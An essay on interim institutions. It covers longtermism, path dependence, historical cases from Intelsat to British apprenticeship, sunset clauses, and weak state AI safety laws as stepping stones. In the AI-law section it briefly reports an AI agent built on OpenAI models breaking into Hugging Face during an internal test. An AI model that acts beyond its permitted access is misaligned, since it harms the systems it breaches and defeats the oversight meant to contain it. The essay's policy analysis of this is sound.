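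The case is harder if the neighbour promises, as part of R, to close its camps in 20 years, because the deal would then maintain the camps for a while but might also end them. The bargain over slavery is a reason to be wary. The Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and its defenders could say that a union would eventually be able to abolish slavery. It did, but only after more than 70 years and a civil war. Margalit's rule would forbid the deal with the neighbour, whereas someone who weighs complicity against a deal's benefits would want to know how credible the promise is.

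### When R affects the very long term

All these limits become harder to defend if R would affect a very long future. Suppose early warning of epidemics would also make it slightly less likely that an engineered disease kills everyone. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, set out the case for institutional longtermism, the view that in evaluating institutions, we should often give significant weight to their very long-term effects. Institutions have large budgets and legal powers, affect how well a society handles many different problems, and tend to last. They may also be more likely than a single donor to make a difference, so the case relies less on tiny probabilities.

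Schmidt and Barrett add that demanding a great deal of an institution is less worrying than demanding it of a person. This point does little to justify Q, because an institution can meet such demands only by getting money or effort from people. Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge that longtermist institutions might ask more of individuals than other institutions do.

Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, or about 10,000 for each person alive today, but warn that all such figures are very rough. On that estimate, if R reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 100 million lives in expectation. If choosing Q over S meant 50,000 more deaths, a continuation probability of one in 2,000 would be enough to justify Q, counting only lives.

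Such numbers are the basis for a challenge to moral limits that Schmidt and Barrett call the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument. According to this argument, when the stakes are very high, the value of the outcomes largely outweighs considerations such as rights and legitimacy. If the stakes are very high whenever institutions significantly affect the long-term future, it follows that outcomes should largely determine which of these institutions we choose. The argument has some appeal because people accept unusual measures in wars and natural disasters. Even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick allowed that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override property rights.

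The obvious objection is that this would license oppression for speculative gains. On the figures above, a one in 2,000 chance of reaching R would be enough to justify the government in detaining people without a hearing, closing the northern clinics, ruling by decree and also sending back the escapees. Schmidt and Barrett mention a more extreme case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked whether the world might need mass surveillance if people could one day build devastating weapons at home.

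How much of this a longtermist has to accept depends on which version of longtermism they hold. An earlier working paper, *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022), defined a strong version on which improving the long-term future is *the* key moral priority in building or shaping institutions. That version leaves little room for rights. A view that instead gives the long term "significant weight" is compatible with firm limits on how to pursue it.

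#### Do the limits hold?

Someone who believes in moral limits can deny that high stakes alone lift them. In an ordinary emergency, the danger is present, the measures are likely to work, and the special powers end when the danger does. Q has none of these features if its justification rests on a one in 2,000 chance of a benefit that may not come for centuries. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that high stakes can make emergency powers legitimate, and that climate change may be such an emergency. Schmidt and Barrett reply that most theorists would deny that a state can become legitimate by doing enough good. They add that longtermists themselves should fear a permanent state of emergency.

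There is also a practical reason to keep the limits firm. Hendrix argues that theorists should distrust their own moral and political judgments, drawing on Michel Foucault's account of power, in which social institutions and accepted knowledge shape each other. Reformers who think they have found the rare case in which detention is justified should expect to be wrong fairly often.

Allowing for moral uncertainty is of limited help. Suppose the reformers are 99% confident that rights are limits and give only 1% credence to the view that the expected number of lives decides the matter. If they multiply credence by stakes, that 1% still contributes 600,000 expected lives when the continuation probability is 0.6, far more than the 50,000. To avoid this, they have to prevent one theory from dominating just because its numbers are largest, for example by looking for a version of Q that is acceptable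 on several moral views.

Uncertainty about the numbers themselves makes more difference. On some views of population ethics, it is no loss if future people never exist. If humanity faces a one in 1,000 risk of extinction every year, it can expect to last only about another 1,000 years. At roughly today's 130 million births a year, that is 130 billion future people instead of 100 trillion. R would then save 130,000 lives in expectation, and the continuation probability would have to be at least 0.38.

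Governments that restrict freedom for the sake of the future have a discouraging record. Schmidt and Barrett note that authoritarian governments have done badly on the environment, as even some defenders of authoritarian climate policy admit. They also cite an attempt to measure how well countries pursue long-term goals, which found a strong correlation with democracy. Democracy may not be the cause, since rich countries tend to be democratic and can more easily afford to plan ahead. But the finding gives no support to the idea that governments must oppress people in order to plan ahead.

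A poor record lowers the continuation probability, but this is not decisive if a probability of one in 2,000 is enough. The record matters more as evidence that the government might keep its new powers. Schmidt and Barrett report the economist Bryan Caplan's worry that AI surveillance and longer lives could let dictators keep power for a very long time. At a continuation probability of 0.6, Q reduces the chance of extinction by 0.6 in a million. If its detention powers increased the chance of a permanent tyranny by one in a million, and such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, the long-term future would count against Q. Nobody can estimate either figure that precisely, so someone who appeals to the far future to justify oppression has no good reason to think that it supports their case.

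Such a sacrifice is often unnecessary. According to Schmidt and Barrett, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that most measures to reduce extinction risk are worth their cost by the ordinary standards of rich countries, even counting only people alive today. If that is true of the epidemic service, the government can defend it to voters without appealing to the distant future.

### Conditions for a permissible Q

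An intermediate institution that passes the calculation should also meet these conditions:

- Reformers have looked for a version of Q that does less harm and would still lead to R. Hardly anyone disputes this.
- Officials do not have to commit clear wrongs, such as imprisoning people without a hearing. People disagree about whether preventing a catastrophe could justify an exception.
- Any restriction of basic liberties is for the sake of liberty and has a fixed end. Rawls made an exception for extreme poverty, and Farrelly and Fuller reject the strict priority of liberty in poor countries.
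- The worst-off do not bear most of the burden, and those who will not live to see R get something in return while they are alive. It is disputed whether the worst-off include future people, and whether reformers should help today's worst-off first even if this means never reaching R.
- The people who live under Q have a real say in adopting and changing it. A fair vote is probably enough for this, although it doesn't entitle the majority to put the burden on a minority.
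- Q does not help to establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. Margalit allows no exceptions, but those who treat complicity as a cost do.
- Anyone who counts R's benefits to the far future also counts the chance that Q does lasting damage. Whether far-future benefits could ever override the other conditions is the most disputed question of all.

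## Why interim institutions last or give way

Suppose the epidemic service meets all these conditions and the government builds it, intending to move on to free health care for everyone after ten years. By the tenth year the service has thousands of employees, expensive laboratories, contracts with foreign partners and a regular place in the budget. The country is better equipped to provide free health care than it was at the start. But voters have stopped worrying about epidemics, and many people now have jobs or contracts to lose. Events during the interim can therefore raise or lower the continuation probability.

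### How Q becomes permanent

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson calls a process "path dependent" if each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes harder. Economists call this increasing returns. Social scientists often use "path dependent" more broadly, to mean only that earlier events affect later ones.

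Pierson illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, and the early draws largely determine it. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red rises from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the expected share only to 50.5%.

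The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns in technology, and Pierson argues that political institutions often meet them too. The epidemic service meets all four. Its laboratories cost a lot to build but much less to keep running. Its inspectors get better at their work. Hospitals and universities adapt their own records and courses to fit the service, and young doctors train for it because they expect it to last, which helps it last. All of this makes Q harder to leave without making it better than R.

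Pierson avoids calling these investments "sunk costs", since economists use that term for money that is gone and should not affect the next decision. Trained inspectors and adapted hospitals remain useful, so it is reasonable to take them into account. Q can therefore last even if nobody acts selfishly or irrationally.

Selfish people who hold authority under Q can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage can grow into a large one. The head of the epidemic service, for example, might get a seat on the committee that sets the health budget and then use it to block spending on anything else. Pierson adds that such power becomes harder to see as it grows, because people stop fighting battles they expect to lose. After 20 years, a lack of open opposition to Q may mean only that its opponents have given up.

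The interim institution, Q, can also relieve the problem that made people want the better institution, R. In Räikkä's example of the religious sect, partial reforms reduced the public pressure for a ban. The effect probably depends on whose problem Q solves. If the epidemic service protects both rich and poor from infection, but only the poor still lack doctors, the most influential voters no longer have a personal reason to support free health care. Q's success can also increase demand for R, since people who have gained something may become more confident in asking for more. There seems to be no good estimate of which effect is more common.

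Q's own rules may prevent change. Pierson notes that politicians often make institutions hard to alter because they expect their rivals to win office, or because a promise is worth more if they cannot easily break it. Founders of Q also want to make it hard to alter, since they fear a return to P. But a rule that requires every member's consent to change protects Q from reformers as well as reactionaries, and gives a veto to whichever member would lose most from R.

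Even without a veto, few politicians have much reason to act, because they would bear the burden of switching now, while most of the benefits would come after they left office. Pierson cites David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who declined in 1981 to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem".

The economists Stephen Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people often get stuck with a bad option when a better one is available, since investors can profit by backing the better one. Pierson replies that this may be true of some products but much less so of political institutions. Investors can't buy shares in a better constitution, few political institutions have competitors that people could switch to, and it is often hard to tell which part of a political system is failing.

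This explains well why institutions change slowly, but not how slowly. Some of Pierson's evidence comes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who found 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). In the late 1990s, 26 were still above that threshold. But all 58 had been unusually successful, so they are not typical, and more than half had still fallen below it.

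The case for Q depends heavily on how quickly Q becomes entrenched. Suppose there is a 10% chance of moving from Q to R in the first year. If the chance stays at 10% every year, the probability of reaching R within 20 years is about 88%. If it shrinks by a fifth each year as people settle into Q, the probability of reaching R is about 37% within ten years and only about 40% over any length of time, which is below the original break-even point of 42%.

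### How Q can lead onward

Increasing returns can also help reformers if R uses what Q has built. A system of free health care could employ the epidemic service's staff and use its laboratories and records, so every year under Q would make R cheaper. If R instead meant closing the laboratories and spending the money on village clinics, it would become harder to reach the longer Q lasted. So founders should work out which parts of Q they would keep under R. They can then build those parts to last and avoid giving anyone a strong interest in keeping the rest.

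Q can also build trust. States that have kept small promises to each other for ten years have some reason to risk larger ones. This works only if the states were tempted to break their promises and the others would have noticed, because a state that keeps a promise it never wanted to break shows very little about whether it can be trusted.

Running Q also gives people information they could not have had at the start. For example, the 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to stabilise prices. Koremenos (2019) reports in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that South American producers wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted flexibility. An agreement with a limited term suited both. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The agreements were no longer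 needed once coffee prices had stabilised, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War had ended. Koremenos compares this to a patient who stops visiting the hospital because a broken leg has healed.

Lastly, Q can create a constituency for R. The workers who win the vote in Gilabert's example can use it to demand social rights. But the people who benefit from Q will push for R only if they expect to do better under it. The epidemic service's inspectors might support free health care if it created more jobs for them, but oppose it if they had to retrain as nurses.

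All of this takes time, and the interim institution becomes more entrenched in the meantime. If training enough doctors takes eight years, the government cannot move to R in year three, when resistance would be weakest. But it gains little by waiting until year 20, because it will have only a few more doctors than in year eight, while far more people will have an interest in stopping the move.

### Five interim institutions

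**Intelsat.** In 1962 the US Congress set up a company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite communications network with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government wanted to win a quick victory in the space race and prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements creating Intelsat, which owned the network while COMSAT managed it. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members with another 12.5%, so the US government could not make them without some European votes.

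In exchange for these favourable terms, the United States had to convene negotiations on definitive agreements. The new arrangement had to keep the principle of a single global system, be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect members' investments and let every party take part in making policy. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the US share of the vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT after a transition that lasted until 1979.

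The United States had tried to prolong the interim terms, which stayed in force while the negotiations continued. These terms were hardest on its allies, who had less influence and could not set up regional systems. Developing countries had no part in the original negotiations. But everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which made it easier for the allies to accept a weak position for a few years and for the United States to promise them a better one later.

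In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They applied it provisionally from 1948 to protect the tariff cuts they had just negotiated, while they prepared a much broader International Trade Organization. The new organization's charter was supposed to replace most of the GATT's rules. But the US Congress never approved the charter, the Truman administration gave up on it in 1950, and the provisional agreement had no expiry date.

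Governments used the GATT for 47 years. They cut tariffs in rounds of negotiation, and membership grew to more than 120. But rich countries kept high barriers against farm products and textiles, which harmed poorer countries that exported them. A government that lost a dispute could also block the ruling. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the GATT in 1995. Its rules made it almost impossible for one country to block a ruling, and members had to accept nearly all of its agreements as a package. Governments ended the old GATT a year later, so a country could not reject the new terms and keep the old ones indefinitely. The WTO took over most of the GATT's rules, which fits the idea that R is easier to reach if it can reuse Q.

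In 1993, South Africa's white minority government, the African National Congress (ANC) and other parties negotiated an interim constitution so that the country could hold its first election open to all races. The ANC wanted an elected assembly to write the final constitution, while the government wanted guarantees before it gave up power. They agreed to give the assembly two years to pass a text by a two-thirds majority. The text had to comply with 34 principles, and a new Constitutional Court would check whether it did. If the assembly could not agree, the dispute would eventually go to a referendum and then, if necessary, to a newly elected assembly.

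The ANC won about 63% of the vote in South Africa's 1994 election, so it needed support from other parties to reach the two-thirds majority required to adopt a final constitution. The Constitutional Court rejected the Constitutional Assembly's first text in September 1996 and approved a revised one in December, which took effect in February 1997. The interim constitution also promised amnesty for political crimes, which denied some victims of apartheid legal redress. Under the law that carried this out, families could not sue a killer who received amnesty after a full confession, or have him prosecuted.

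When West German politicians adopted the Basic Law in 1949, they avoided calling it a constitution because they did not want to treat the division of Germany as permanent. Under Article 146, it would lapse when a constitution freely adopted by the German people took effect. But there was no deadline, and nobody had a duty to start writing the new constitution.

When reunification came in 1990, another article allowed East Germany to join under the existing Basic Law. This was much faster than writing a new constitution, and East Germany's freely elected parliament chose it. But it put 16 million East Germans under a constitution they had played no part in writing. Entrenchment could explain why the Basic Law lasted, since West Germany had 40 years of court decisions and political habits based on it. But the Basic Law had also worked well and a new constitution might not have been much better,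 so an interim institution that lasts has not necessarily failed.

Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire from August 1834, but required most freed people over six to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices". Field workers had to work up to 45 hours a week without wages. Apprenticeship's official purpose was to prepare freed people for freedom, but it also guaranteed labour for the plantations. It was to end in 1838 for domestic and other non-field workers and in 1840 for field workers.

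Campaigners in Britain publicised floggings and other cruelty, and pressure grew to end the interim arrangement early. Caribbean legislatures freed everyone in August 1838, partly because it would have been hard to keep field workers bound after freeing the others. The former slaves endured unpaid work and punishment during the interim, while Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation.

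| Interim institution | If nobody agreed on the next step | How long it lasted | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim agreements | The interim terms continued | 8½ years | Renegotiated agreements |
| The provisional GATT | The interim terms continued | 47 years | A different organisation from the one its founders planned |
| South Africa's interim constitution | A referendum, then a new assembly | Under 3 years | A final constitution |
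| West Germany's Basic Law | The interim terms continued | 77 years so far | Nothing |
| British apprenticeship | Freedom on a fixed date | 4 years | Freedom, two years early for field workers |

The two shortest interims were those in which doing nothing would not simply have preserved Q. This suggests that founders should pay close attention to what happens by default. But in both cases a powerful movement was also demanding change, and a movement strong enough to win good terms for the next step may be strong enough to achieve it without them.

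Five cases are also too few to estimate how often interim institutions give way, and these five are famous. Interim institutions that collapsed within a year attract less attention, and people forget that some permanent institutions were meant to be temporary. The British Parliament, for example, revived income tax in 1842 for three years, and it is still formally an annual tax that Parliament has to renew.

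Even when a successor arrives, the interim institution may not have caused it. Antigua's legislature chose to skip apprenticeship and free everyone in 1834, and the island avoided the disorder that many planters had predicted, so apprenticeship was probably unnecessary there. Namibia's elected assembly adopted a final constitution in about three months in 1990 without an interim one like South Africa's, though it too worked from principles agreed beforehand. European countries might have forced a renegotiation of Intelsat as their technology improved, even without a promise of one. South Africa's interim constitution is perhaps the most likely to have mattered, because the old government would hardly have agreed to the election without its guarantees.

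### Do expiry dates end anything?

The simplest way to stop Q from becoming permanent is a "sunset clause", which makes Q expire unless legislators renew it. The clause is supposed to make Q easier to adopt and easier to end, but the evidence for each claim is mixed.

*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of time limits in 1,025 randomly selected bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009. About 31% of the bills had some time limit, and 13% of these passed, compared with 5% of the others. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset clause to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60%. But legislators choose which bills to limit, and they may add limits when a bill is already close to passing.

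Underhill and Ayres avoided this problem with an experiment that randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law on drug overdoses or health care for the poor. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and either no expiry date, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation. Expiry dates did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres suggest several explanations, including that Republicans controlled the White House and the Senate at the time of the survey. If the pattern is general, a reformer whose opponents are conservative would gain little from offering an expiry date.

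Time limits seem to help states reach agreement. In a random sample of treaties, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long when an agreement had no end date. Permanent agreements may also deal with harder subjects, so the end date may not explain the whole difference. But it makes sense that people bargain less hard over terms they can soon change. States often use end dates. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos found them in more than 80% of a sample of economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones.

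The most discouraging evidence on whether temporary measures end comes from Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*. They asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis whether to let security services use physical force when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects. When the policy was new, 59% approved it, but 75% approved an extension when it was already in force and about to expire. Approval did not differ significantly between a policy that had existed for six months and one that had existed for five years, so a shorter trial period might not prevent this increase in support.

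Calling a new policy temporary did not significantly increase approval when people considered it alone. But when another experiment let 395 people choose among three options, about 44% chose temporary approval, 18% permanent approval and 39% rejection. These results suggest that people may accept as a compromise something they would not accept permanently, and then become more willing to keep it. The participants were not legislators, though, and some may have assumed that the government would propose an extension only if the policy had worked.

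Legislatures let many temporary laws lapse. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) describes a study of the Israeli parliament, which found that most of the temporary laws it examined had expired. The share of all laws that were temporary had risen from about 3% in the first parliament to 15% in the nineteenth. A temporary law may expire because its job is done, so a lapse is not always a victory for reformers. Other temporary measures last much longer than planned. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) reports that a Supreme Court judge asked, "How long does a temporary provision remain temporary?" after the Israeli government had kept extending a temporary rule on security guards' guns for five years.

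An expiry date does little if nothing happens when it passes. The US Congress usually authorises programmes for a fixed number of years and votes on their funding separately, so it can keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 authorisations that expired before 2026, 512 of which were associated with $494 billion of funding for that year. In its report for 2024, the office found that 49% of the authorisations it listed had expired at least a decade earlier, the oldest in 1980.

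Reviews also take work. Many US states adopted laws under which agencies would close unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. Underhill and Ayres cite a survey by Richard Kearney, who found that 12 states had dropped these reviews for reasons including their cost, lobbying by interest groups and disappointment that so few agencies closed. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes more recent research that covers states from 1963 to 2022 and distinguishes expiry dates for agencies from those for individual rules. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that expiry dates for agencies had the most consistent benefits, and that expiry dates become symbolic when nobody believes the threat of expiry. The research is about economic effects, so it does not show how often a better institution replaces a temporary one.

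Expiry dates can even help make a policy permanent. The Republican tax cuts of 2017 were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years with their expiry dates and $2.2 trillion without them. Critics objected that the dates hid the real cost because a later Congress would probably renew the cuts. In 2025, Congress made most of the expiring cuts to personal income tax permanent. By contrast, the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired after ten years, and its supporters have not restored it. Taxpayers would have noticed a tax rise immediately, while the end of the weapons ban pleased a well-organised group. So an expiry date is most likely to end an institution whose beneficiaries are weak, which is often the kind reformers would most like to keep.

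What follows expiry also matters to supporters of Q. Apprenticeship expired into freedom, which was R, but when an ordinary law expires, people go back to P. In the earlier invented example, if a year at P is worth 30 and the continuation probability is 0.4, Q is worth 2,960 and S is worth 3,000. An expiry date after ten years might raise the chance of R to 0.5, because nobody could put off the decision, but also create a 0.3 chance of falling back to P. Q would then be worth 3,080, and reformers should prefer it to S. If the expiry date raised the chance of R only to 0.45 and the chance of falling back were 0.35, Q would be worth 2,940, and reformers would do better without the clause.

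The threat of expiry also has to worry the opponents of R. If they would be happy to return to P, they can just wait for Q to expire. If they depend on Q more than the reformers do, an approaching deadline gives the reformers a chance to demand R. If both sides fear a return to P and cannot agree on R, they are likely to renew Q, which may be why so many temporary arrangements last.

### Securing the next step in other ways

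**A duty to renegotiate.** Founders can require later negotiations without letting Q lapse in the meantime. This avoids the danger of falling back to P, but members who prefer Q can attend every meeting without agreeing to anything. It helps to specify who must call the talks and who must prepare proposals, as Intelsat's founders did and the Basic Law did not. It helps even more if those who benefit from Q expect their bargaining position to worsen, because they then have a reason to settle early. If they expect it to improve, the duty may produce talks but no agreement.

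Founders can tie the next step to a trigger, such as an event or a finding, instead of a date. Underhill and Ayres describe one kind of law that the legislature may renew if an evaluation goes well. Under a second kind, a good result keeps the law in force automatically, so anyone who wants to end it has to win a vote. The second kind could also move people from the interim institution to the better one. In 2010 Congress voted to let openly gay people serve in the US military, subject to a review and certification that the forces were ready. The change took effect in September 2011 without another vote.

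An automatic trigger needs a condition that is hard to manipulate. If free health care begins when the epidemic service certifies that the country has enough doctors, and the service expects to lose money from the change, it may never certify this. It would be safer to have an independent auditor decide or to use a simple count of doctors.

A scheduled review can also make Q permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons got new promises of progress on disarmament in return, but they gave up the chance to make a later extension depend on whether the nuclear powers kept those promises.

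**Supermajorities.** A two-thirds rule for adopting the better institution, R, reassures minorities, who might otherwise refuse to accept the interim one, Q. It also lets one-third of the members keep Q in place. South Africa's negotiators dealt with this by providing for a referendum if the assembly could not agree, in which a text needed only 60% of the vote. The ANC had won about 63% in the election, so the smaller parties had good reason to compromise before a referendum. At Intelsat, a two-thirds majority could amend any disputed parts of the new agreements, so no single member could block the result. A unanimity rule would have let the United States keep its guaranteed majority.

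People who fear the better institution (R) may accept the interim one (Q) if they know in advance what R cannot do to them. Intelsat's founders and South Africa's negotiators both set tests that the successor had to meet, but only South Africa had a court to apply them, and the court sent the first constitutional text back. Intelsat's members judged their own work. They kept the language of a single global system, as the interim agreements required, but added a procedure for countries that wanted to set up separate systems.

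That flexibility may have been sensible, since European countries had good reasons to want their own satellites. The drawback of strict tests is that the people who negotiate Q, often while the old rulers are still powerful, restrict everyone who comes later. Tests that protect basic rights are easier to justify than tests that protect the founders' property or seats in government. South Africa's negotiators set an end date for some of these narrower guarantees. The larger parties had a right to cabinet seats only until 1999, while the final constitution had to keep protecting fundamental rights.

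## Weak AI laws and company rules as first steps

Most AI safety laws so far are weak by the standards of the people who campaigned for them. Some of them fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, and want governments to license it, stop dangerous models, or ban superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything). A law that makes companies publish their safety plans does little of this. These campaigners support it mainly because it might make stronger laws easier to pass, so for them the weak law is Q and a strong one is R.

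### What the first state laws require

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated AI developers, the operators of the computing clusters they use, and auditors. One of its most controversial clauses would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had also written SB 1047. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

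SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

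The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same size thresholds. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and does not protect whistleblowers. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for advanced AI by the think tank CSIS, earlier versions of both bills would have required independent audits. Legislators removed that requirement, so companies only have to disclose whether they use outside auditors.

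Supporters did not present these laws as sufficient. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would prefer federal rules but backed SB 53 because AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to reach agreement. In September 2026 the lead legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called them the strongest state laws of their kind "so far" (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They also asked AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development, but said this would not replace government action.

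Backing SB 53 required little sacrifice because the stronger law was no longer available after the veto. Its supporters had no S to give up, so even a small chance of reaching R counted in SB 53's favour.

### Do small steps make larger ones easier?

Under a weak law, incident reports could alert voters to dangers they would otherwise not hear about. Officials who enforce the law would learn which companies can build advanced models and how to supervise them, knowledge they would need to enforce a ban. Legislators who have regulated AI once may find it less alarming to do so again.

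The idea that legislators get used to regulating AI resembles what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser found that about 17% of Californian householders agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns, compared with 76% of those who had first been asked to display a tiny sign on the same subject. But in 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments and found mixed evidence for the effect, with some results in the opposite direction.

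Even if the effect were strong, we could infer little from it about legislatures. The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as helpful. A senator who voted for SB 53 might likewise come to see herself as a supporter of AI safety. But she may lose her seat before the next bill, which also needs the votes of colleagues who opposed the first one. Nobody in the experiments lobbied against the second request, whereas AI companies have more reason to fight a strict law than a lenient one. The Israeli survey in which people became more willing to extend an interrogation policy once it was in force is a little closer to politics, but it concerned keeping a policy, not strengthening it.

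Strong laws have followed some weak ones but not others, so history does not settle whether weak laws help bring about strong ones. Even when a strong law does follow, growing public concern may have caused both.

California illustrates the problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. SB 53 did not cover the breach, and Wiener called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom then signed two more laws, one setting up a framework for independent audits and the other creating a state register of auditors and standards for their independence (CBS News, *California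 adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Within about a year of SB 53's signing, California had restored part of what legislators had removed from it.

There is some reason to think that SB 53 raised the chance of stronger rules, but we cannot tell by how much from one state's experience. The law may have helped because amending an existing law is easier than writing a new one, and OpenAI asked for an amendment. But the breach probably did more to change minds than the law did, and the law's reporting rules did not bring the breach to light. If California had had no law, legislators might have responded to the breach with something stronger. Illinois went straight to compulsory audits in its own law, SB 315, although its legislators could borrow most of the rest from California and New York.

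A frightening incident may also fail to produce a law that would cover the next one. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began inside a test.

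### Fatigue and lost time

A weak law can also make people less interested in a strong one. Once SB 53 exists, a company can answer calls for licensing by saying that the state already regulates AI safety. Newsom similarly objected that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. The objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which also covers only large models and requires less of their developers. The danger is probably greatest if nothing goes visibly wrong for several years, since voters may then credit the law for good luck.

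Campaigning for a weak law also uses up effort. This hardly matters if an organisation that spends most of its time on a ban publishes a short statement supporting SB 53. It matters much more if the organisation spends a year lobbying for a weak federal law when it could have lobbied for a strong one.

Lost time may be more serious than lost effort. On the invented figures used earlier, people who cared about the next 50 years and could reach R after ten needed a continuation probability of 0.42 to prefer Q to S. Suppose instead that AI developments in the next five years will decide most of what matters. The break-even probability is still 0.42 if a weak law takes one year to lead to a strong one, but it rises to 0.83 if that takes three years, and if it takes five, no probability is high enough. Someone who expects superintelligence soon therefore has good reason to be impatient with long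 sequences of reform, even if each step is likely to lead to the next.

### A model in which weak rules reduce safety

In the cases so far, Q has been better than nothing, at least for a while. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes how a weak rule could make AI less safe than no rule at all.

Their model has two players. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The developer then chooses how much to invest in safety, and the specialist chooses how much to add. They sell the product and share the revenue, and either can walk away if the deal would lose them money.

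In the simplest version, customers care only about safety. If the developer brings safety to a level b₀ and the specialist raises it to b₁, the revenue is b₁. The developer pays b₀² and the specialist pays (b₁ − b₀)², so for both, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. The table shows the results if they split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
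|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If a rule requires the specialist to bring the total to 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to make up the difference and can still make a small profit. The specialist does only what the rule requires, so the product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and lower minimums in that range do more harm. A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to ignore the rule and invest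 as before.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule aimed at the specialist will backfire in a wide range of such games, including games in which customers also care about performance. They need to assume that costs rise in roughly this way and that both players would invest in safety without regulation.

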